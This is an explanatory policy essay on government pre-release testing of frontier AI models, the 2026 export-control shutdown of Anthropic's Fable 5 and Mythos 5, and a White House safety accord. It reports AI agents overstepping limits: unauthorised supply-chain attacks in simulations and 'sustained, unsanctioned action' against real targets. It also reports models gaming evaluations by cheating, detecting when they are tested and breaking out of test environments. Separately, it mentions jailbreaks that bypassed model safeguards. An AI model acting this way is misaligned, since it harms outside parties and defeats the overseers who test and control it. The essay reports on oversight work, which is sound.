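AISI may have had much less access a year earlier. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the first version of that model, argued that Anthropic had given AISI only the shallowest access, but it inferred this from the company not mentioning more. Google DeepMind had by then let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post argued more convincingly that users may draw out abilities that a brief outside test missed, because they have far more time than evaluators and will have better techniques later.

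Testers ask the model questions and grade its answers, usually with a second model and a human check. They also run it as an agent, giving it software tools and a task on a virtual computer for up to a set number of steps. Scientists watch it work on problems in their own field, and red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The tests usually cover hacking, biology, the model's ability to do software and AI research, and the strength of its safeguards. AISI has since added tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. CAISI can also draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the US government.

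Before release, the institute tells the developer what it found, and any publication comes later. The developer decides whether and when to release the model, and the agreements give neither institute a veto. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect how and when models came out. A worrying result could also reach officials with legal powers, such as the power to impose export controls, as the US government did on Anthropic in June 2026.

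### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The British and American institutes published their first two joint tests in late 2024, and these still help show what such a test can establish. The institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with three or four existing ones. The figures below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

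| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

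In the machine-learning test, 0% means the model made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human improvement. The other figures are shares of tasks solved. The institutes concluded that o1 performed about as well as existing models except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no other model had solved.

The results for the comparison models show how much scores depend on the set-up. In November, none of four models, including the upgraded Sonnet, solved more than 36% of the British apprentice-level tasks. In December, when the same four were compared with o1, the best of them solved 46%. On the American machine-learning test, Sonnet scored 57% in November, but none of the four, Sonnet included, scored above 49% in December. The models had probably not changed, so the institutes must have altered how they ran or scored the tests, or chance played a large part.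 The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. A ten-point gap between two models tested in different months may therefore not reflect any difference in ability.

On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes scored above them when the American testers gave it specialist biology software. AISI withheld its biology findings on both models.

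The version of o1 that the testers received often failed to use tools or format its output properly, so they had to build workarounds. They cautioned that a better-optimised version might do better on many of the tests. Anyone who tests a model before it is finished risks underestimating it in this way.

Both institutes also tried to bypass Sonnet's safeguards. The American institute succeeded in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, and the British institute could do so routinely. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. The release was defensible because the tests had shown no large increase in dangerous capabilities and, as the institutes noted, a developer can have other protections against misuse. However, the decision was Anthropic's alone, and would have been even if the biology scores had been alarming.

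### What the institutes have found since

AISI's later results show that models have quickly become better at hacking. Their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, which cites the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report. In 2025 a model also completed its first expert-level task, which can require ten years of experience.

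In 2026 UK AISI relied more on simulated attacks in which a model must complete a long series of steps across a network. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that an early version of Mythos did significantly better on these simulations than previous models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one from beginning to end. In May, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months, a rate at which a reassuring test result goes out of date within a year.

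Government institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement, because anyone can download them, and some of the most useful findings have come from these tests. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In July AISI and CAISI jointly reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was still behind the leading American closed models. If these estimates are right, a safeguard on a closed model delays the spread of a hacking ability by perhaps half a year, which may be enough time to repair the most exposed systems.

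AISI has also begun to test what models do without being asked. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. AISI had tested Astra before its release but published this finding afterwards.

By then something similar had happened outside a simulation, when AI agents in a routine hacking test at AISI took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, tightened the security of its tests, and in October examined why the model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute deserves credit for its openness, but a developer that hands over a model with fewer safeguards now has to consider how well the testers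 can contain it.

### Findings that led to repairs

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with agreements from 2024, have both changed safeguards because of what the institutes found. Each published an account of this work in September 2025, and NIST wrote that the research had produced "concrete security improvements" at both.

CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and built a demonstration attack that could bypass its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day, according to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarises the company's post. AISI concentrated on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. According to LLMBase's summary, it sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports between May and August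 2025. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, stricter policy enforcement, and extra training for the classifiers that screen for dangerous material.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI access to its systems at several stages of development. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company says the institutes' officials have expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and that their feedback helped its systems withstand sophisticated misuse. Ongoing access is better for finding weaknesses than a single test before launch, because the company still has time to make design changes.

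Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* described previously undiscovered vulnerabilities, but it also relied on what the companies said. I would still be surprised if the central claims were false, because staff at two government institutes could have contradicted them.

 

Repairs like these cost a company little and make its product easier to sell. None of the published accounts describes a developer postponing a release because of what an institute found.

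### Short tests and missing results

In their summaries of the 2024 tests, the institutes said they had worked for a "limited period" with "finite resources", and called the findings preliminary. AISI has since shown that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent can use changes both the agent's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A test that stops early can therefore understate what a determined user could do with the same model.

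Tests can also overstate a model's skill, because a model may reach the answer by a forbidden route. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Models may also detect that they are being tested, and might then behave better than they would elsewhere. In an experiment that AISI published in April, an open-source agent inside an isolated test system identified the institute and one of its staff, despite countermeasures. Checking for either problem means reading long records of what the agent did, which is hard to fit in before a launch.

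The institutes also depend on the developer's goodwill for any access to a model. Isaac and Larter (2025), both Google DeepMind staff, wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. Yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving it to AISI first, and no published agreement required early access.

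Outsiders see only part of the results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but NIST's announcement did not list them. AISI publishes much more, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency and better public understanding as reasons for doing so. Still, AISI's list of its work up to late October 2026 has separate entries on named models from OpenAI and Anthropic but none on a Google or Microsoft model. Some secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could use a detailed biology result to choose a model, but that doesn't explain why the public can read about one company's hacking scores and not another's.

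### Which government tests first

In 2024 the US and UK institutes tested the same models in the same period before release. The White House and the UK government later agreed, in a *Memorandum of Understanding*, to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including their work to understand the most advanced models. In September 2026 the White House put that cooperation in doubt.

On 10 September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The US government's role became public two weeks later. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman,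 2026). A senior official said that the government wanted to be sure the systems were secure before allies received them, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 but said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic said it had at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and was working with the US government to widen access. Kommersant dates the White House request to late September and says Anthropic restricted AISI's access afterwards. But Ticong had reported on 10 September that Anthropic had refused to give AISI access, so the company had either declined on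 its own or acted on an earlier request.

The White House had formally asked only to go first, but this could keep AISI from testing a model before launch. The American review can last up to 30 days, and a developer that has finished it has a strong commercial reason to launch immediately instead of waiting for a second government. The American concern about security had some basis, since AISI had just had an incident in its own test environment. But the 2024 tests had shown that two governments could work side by side, and AISI has a larger budget and a longer public record than CAISI.

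The White House soon backed down and again allowed American developers to give AISI early access to their models, the Telegraph reported on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. British ministers had no legal power to demand the models during the dispute, and they would have none if the White House reversed its decision.

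### CAISI and the White House

CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, was meanwhile becoming less separate from the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked companies to keep models from AISI. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

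In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former government officials who described the White House arrangement as informal. They said someone had asked the centre's officials to report to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account fits the earlier one, for which The Information cited a White House official.

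The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It replied with a statement about the SI Force and the report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned, and promised continued American leadership in AI.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more of the influence and money it needs. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more funding and support.

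CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This makes the argument about independence hard to settle. If CAISI published its results as AISI does, other researchers could compare the two institutes' findings on the same model and notice if one had been softened. Without publication, only CAISI, the White House and the developer would know about such a change.

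## US government review before release, and the order that took two models offline

Donald Trump began his second term by setting out to free AI from government constraints. In May 2026, his White House was preparing to vet the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI was already testing models by agreement for several kinds of risk, but the White House was now particularly worried about models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

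### Mythos and the draft order

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos could find unknown flaws in code that human experts had searched for decades, and combine them into a complete attack. When Anthropic introduced the model in April, it gave access to only 12 partners, all American technology or financial companies. This programme, Project Glasswing, was set up so that they could repair their own software before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

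Foreign governments and companies wanted the same protection. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic had submitted, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The White House said it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without any such threat, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026).

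The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order on reviewing such models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, but some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Models were improving so quickly that a new one held back for 90 days might no longer be among the leaders when it came out.

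On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order with a 30-day limit. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order was substantially the same as the earlier drafts. Companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### What EO 14409 provides

Much of EO 14409 is about defending government networks. Section 3 sets up the review of new models and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

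The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House text leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the status of a particular model, or both. The NSA will probably apply the benchmark as well as help build it.

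Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

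The order sets no length for partner access, so partners may get the model well before the public does. A developer that gave the government 30 days and its partners another 45 would launch two and a half months after handing the model to the government. The order also sets no minimum for government access, so two days would satisfy its wording.

The order does not define a trusted partner. It says that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, and it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The arrangement resembles Glasswing, except that officials now help choose the partners from the start. The order does not say who decides if the developer wants a partner that officials distrust, although the administration and Anthropic had just fallen out over such a case.

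The last part of section 3 bars officials from using the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Sacks secured this clause because he feared that the biggest laboratories would capture a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws, including the export-control law that the Commerce Department used ten days later.

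### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to release Mythos publicly, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

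The framework under EO 14409 did not exist yet, but the government had already inspected Fable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had also told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection. The company later said it had explicit approval.

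On Thursday, during a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, including those from other developers, Herrera and Nolan reported. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

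Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' first report described a failed request to pause the release, but its fuller account placed the request on Friday, when Fable had already been public for three days. If officials had asked before the launch, Anthropic would look careless for ignoring a warning. The published accounts mostly support the later date, which would make officials look careless for letting the launch go ahead and then changing their minds.

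At 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. The letter barred foreign nationals from using the models without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

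The Commerce Department used a rule about foreigners to take the models offline for Americans too. Amodei called Lutnick that night to point out that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### The legal basis

The department sent an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. This was the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

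*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, identifies several legal difficulties. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreign person.

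Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, so the courts may never rule on whether they were lawful.

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export-control statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic.

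Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review because letters of this kind did not need one. He denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. CAISI's position is awkward because companies give it their models voluntarily, partly in the hope of avoiding compulsion, while the department also relies on its assessments when deciding whether to compel them.

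### Why the administration acted

Sacks gave the administration's version on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort", in remarks quoted by the privacy association IAPP. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

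There were other explanations. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. But the Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

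More than one of these reasons could be true, and the jailbreak alone does not explain why the order covered both models. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, so a way around Fable's safeguards revealed little about the danger from Mythos 5. Concern about who those partners were, or about unprepared government systems, explains the order's scope much better. The jailbreak probably determined when the administration acted, and it mattered for Fable, which stayed offline until Anthropic had changed the model's safeguards.

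Personal and political hostility may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth brought up that dispute the day after the shutdown, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", a standard that a company can't test a model against before launch.

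Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" EO 14409. The complaint is weak because the order was voluntary, was only a week old when Fable came out, and still had no framework for developers to follow. Anthropic could have waited for one, but the order included no request to do so.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. It argued that the government should not recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds, and that holding every developer to the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the research. More than 80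 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter saying that the government had overstated the threat.

These arguments are persuasive about this bypass, but they do not fully answer the government's concern. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. If a model has much greater abilities behind its safeguards, even a minor breach is a reason to check whether a worse one is possible. That concern would justify urgent testing more easily than it would justify a 90-minute deadline.

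Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the United States to be able to block the release of models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. It objected to the order because it believed this power should come from a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

### How access returned

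Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse. According to the US official cited by Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, while CAISI and the NSA thought its changes were not enough and demanded more. The heads of several agencies then approved the changes one by one.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. The list consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again. Fable remained under the controls, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

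Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. The law firm Spencer Fane objected in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the department's letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

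Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to major models and their safeguards, help from its staff, and a large allocation of computing power. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the problem's severity.

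Anthropic added that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the case for the recall looks weaker. But this is Anthropic's summary, and it seems to conflict with the official's account of CAISI demanding further fixes. CAISI is unlikely to publish its own findings. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that, days after Trump signed EO 14409, officials told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public.

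Other developers soon went through reviews too. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after sharing the partners' names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

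### The July talks and the August framework

These reviews had no agreed rules, so release dates were hard to predict. The Financial Times reported in early July, as Stan noted, that officials and companies might announce voluntary standards within a week, but the talks lasted all month. At the end of July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). By then, Kessler had told Congress that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not follow the order's pathway.

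On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day officials went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

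Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Their description differs from the order in several ways.

| Subject | EO 14409 | The framework, according to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
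| Open models | No mention | Excluded, and free of restrictions under the framework once released |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
| Who is involved | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting others | Officials from across the administration conduct the review |
| Protecting the model | Security and confidentiality rules to follow | Secure storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs |
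| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly by the developer and the government | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testers are then less likely to misjudge a model because it is unfinished, as may have happened with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But the developer has little time to change the design if testers find a serious problem.

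The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Some Chinese open models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A review before release would therefore be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. But Chinese developers would be very unlikely to submit their models to the NSA, so covering open models would mainly burden American companies such as Nvidia, which publishes open models and had staff at the meetings. The administration may have had doubts about the exclusion too. A day after Axios reported the exclusion, Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

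### The dispute over secrecy

The White House gave no public reason for withholding the framework and declined to comment when Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported this. EO 14409 requires a classified benchmark but lets officials publish or withhold the framework.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller companies complained of a more practical problem. A large developer that has read the framework can plan a launch around it, while a start-up that officials didn't invite cannot tell what would bring its next model under review. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start in AI. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the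 organisers of the August preview also largely left out open-source developers.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups put a similar argument to Trump. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group often at odds with it. They accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework for national security, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They warned that the framework could otherwise entrench the largest companies and help them capture their regulator.

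Secrecy also makes it harder to check the NSA. The agency helps to design the benchmark, and its director makes the determination based on it. As an intelligence agency, it may want to use models that are good at hacking in its own work. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot see the threshold, and EO 14409 creates no rights enforceable in court. Involving several agencies in the review may help, but outsiders do not know what happens when the agencies disagree.

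The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that the review could miss dangerous models if its criteria were too narrow or it was too short. The reported framework leaves out open models and probably many less advanced ones, so the concern about narrow criteria was justified. Outsiders cannot judge whether 30 days is long enough without knowing which tests the government runs.

A commentary in Semafor defended some of the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the real value of the review is to give the government a head start on new abilities for cyber attack and defence. A government would want to keep that private. There is also a good case for hiding the benchmark, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. However, neither argument requires hiding the timetable, the rules for protecting a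 company's model or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. If the main purpose is to give the government a head start, the public has a reason to know this, so that people do not mistake a completed review for a safety certificate.

The case for speed was stronger in June than it is now. Anthropic and OpenAI had finished models waiting, and a public consultation would have taken much longer than the 60 days Trump allowed. Officials could reasonably negotiate first with the few companies that had models ready. But publishing the finished framework would not have delayed any release.

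The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no later publication is known.

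## The White House accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

Trump hosted the heads of the largest American AI companies at the White House on 29 September 2026, when the review framework was still secret. The accord they signed that day was public and about a page long. It covers what companies should check themselves, from training onwards, while the framework covers what the government checks before a release.

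Trump published the accord as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

### Four layers of control

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company; its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day. Trump signed too. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had signed the White House pledges in 2023 and Microsoft has testing agreements with the British and American institutes.

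The accord calls for each company to set up four layers of "controls and audits". *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reproduces most of the text. The first layer is internal controls that monitor what the company's models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. These controls must work during both training and deployment, deal with hacking, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems on their own. Mascellino connected the last requirement with a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

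An internal team then checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company has dealt with what they found.

Large companies already organise their accounts in much this way. Staff keep the books, internal auditors check the staff, an outside accounting firm checks the company, and a committee of the board hears from both sets of auditors. But the accord has no equivalent to the detailed standards, written outside the company, that an accounting firm follows, or to the serious legal trouble the firm can get into for approving false accounts.

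The outside auditor is new, since the 2023 pledges named nobody to check on the companies. Unlike earlier commitments, the accord doesn't include any requirement or request that companies publish their results or share them with the government, and it has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to withhold a model that the company can't make safe. If an auditor finds a problem, the company has to fix it but can apparently keep selling the model in the meantime.

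The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They promised to carry out these steps whether or not a law requires it. The text says that writing the steps into law "may make sense" over time, but it doesn't oblige any signatory to support a bill. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the wording on legislation a vague reference that preserves the possibility of a tougher federal regime.

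### What "morally binding" adds

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and called it morally binding. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. No court can order a signatory to hire an auditor, and no agency can fine it for not hiring one.

A moral obligation can still have some effect. Senior executives signed a short list of commitments, and most are easy to check. For example, a journalist can ask Meta in January who its auditor is. The companies also know what this administration can do to a developer that displeases it, since the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June. But officials could use or withhold that pressure whether or not a company has kept its promises under the accord.

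Ordinary law may constrain companies more than the phrase does. A company that advertised an audit it never had could face a claim of deceiving its customers, the kind of case the Federal Trade Commission brings. Trump did not seem to have this in mind. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI but, as Duball noted, left out the commission.

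Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex, although the document he had just signed calls for outsiders to do something close to that.

### The SI Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the SI Force, which now follows up on the accord. Jay Clayton chairs it, and its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist.

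Stan reported that the force divided up its work in October. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents. The president's science advisers are writing the report on AI risks, which will cover threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last topic overlaps most with the accord and is the one that could give auditors something to measure against.

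The charter gives the force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. In the week of the first meeting, the force's leaders warned companies that slow notification, poor corrective action and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The accord gives the leaders no penalty to impose, so any punishment would have to come from an agency acting under another law.

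### The deadlines

The accord had no dates for two months. On 3 December, after the force's leaders met with the companies and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, the White House posted a set of deadlines on X. Stan lists what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
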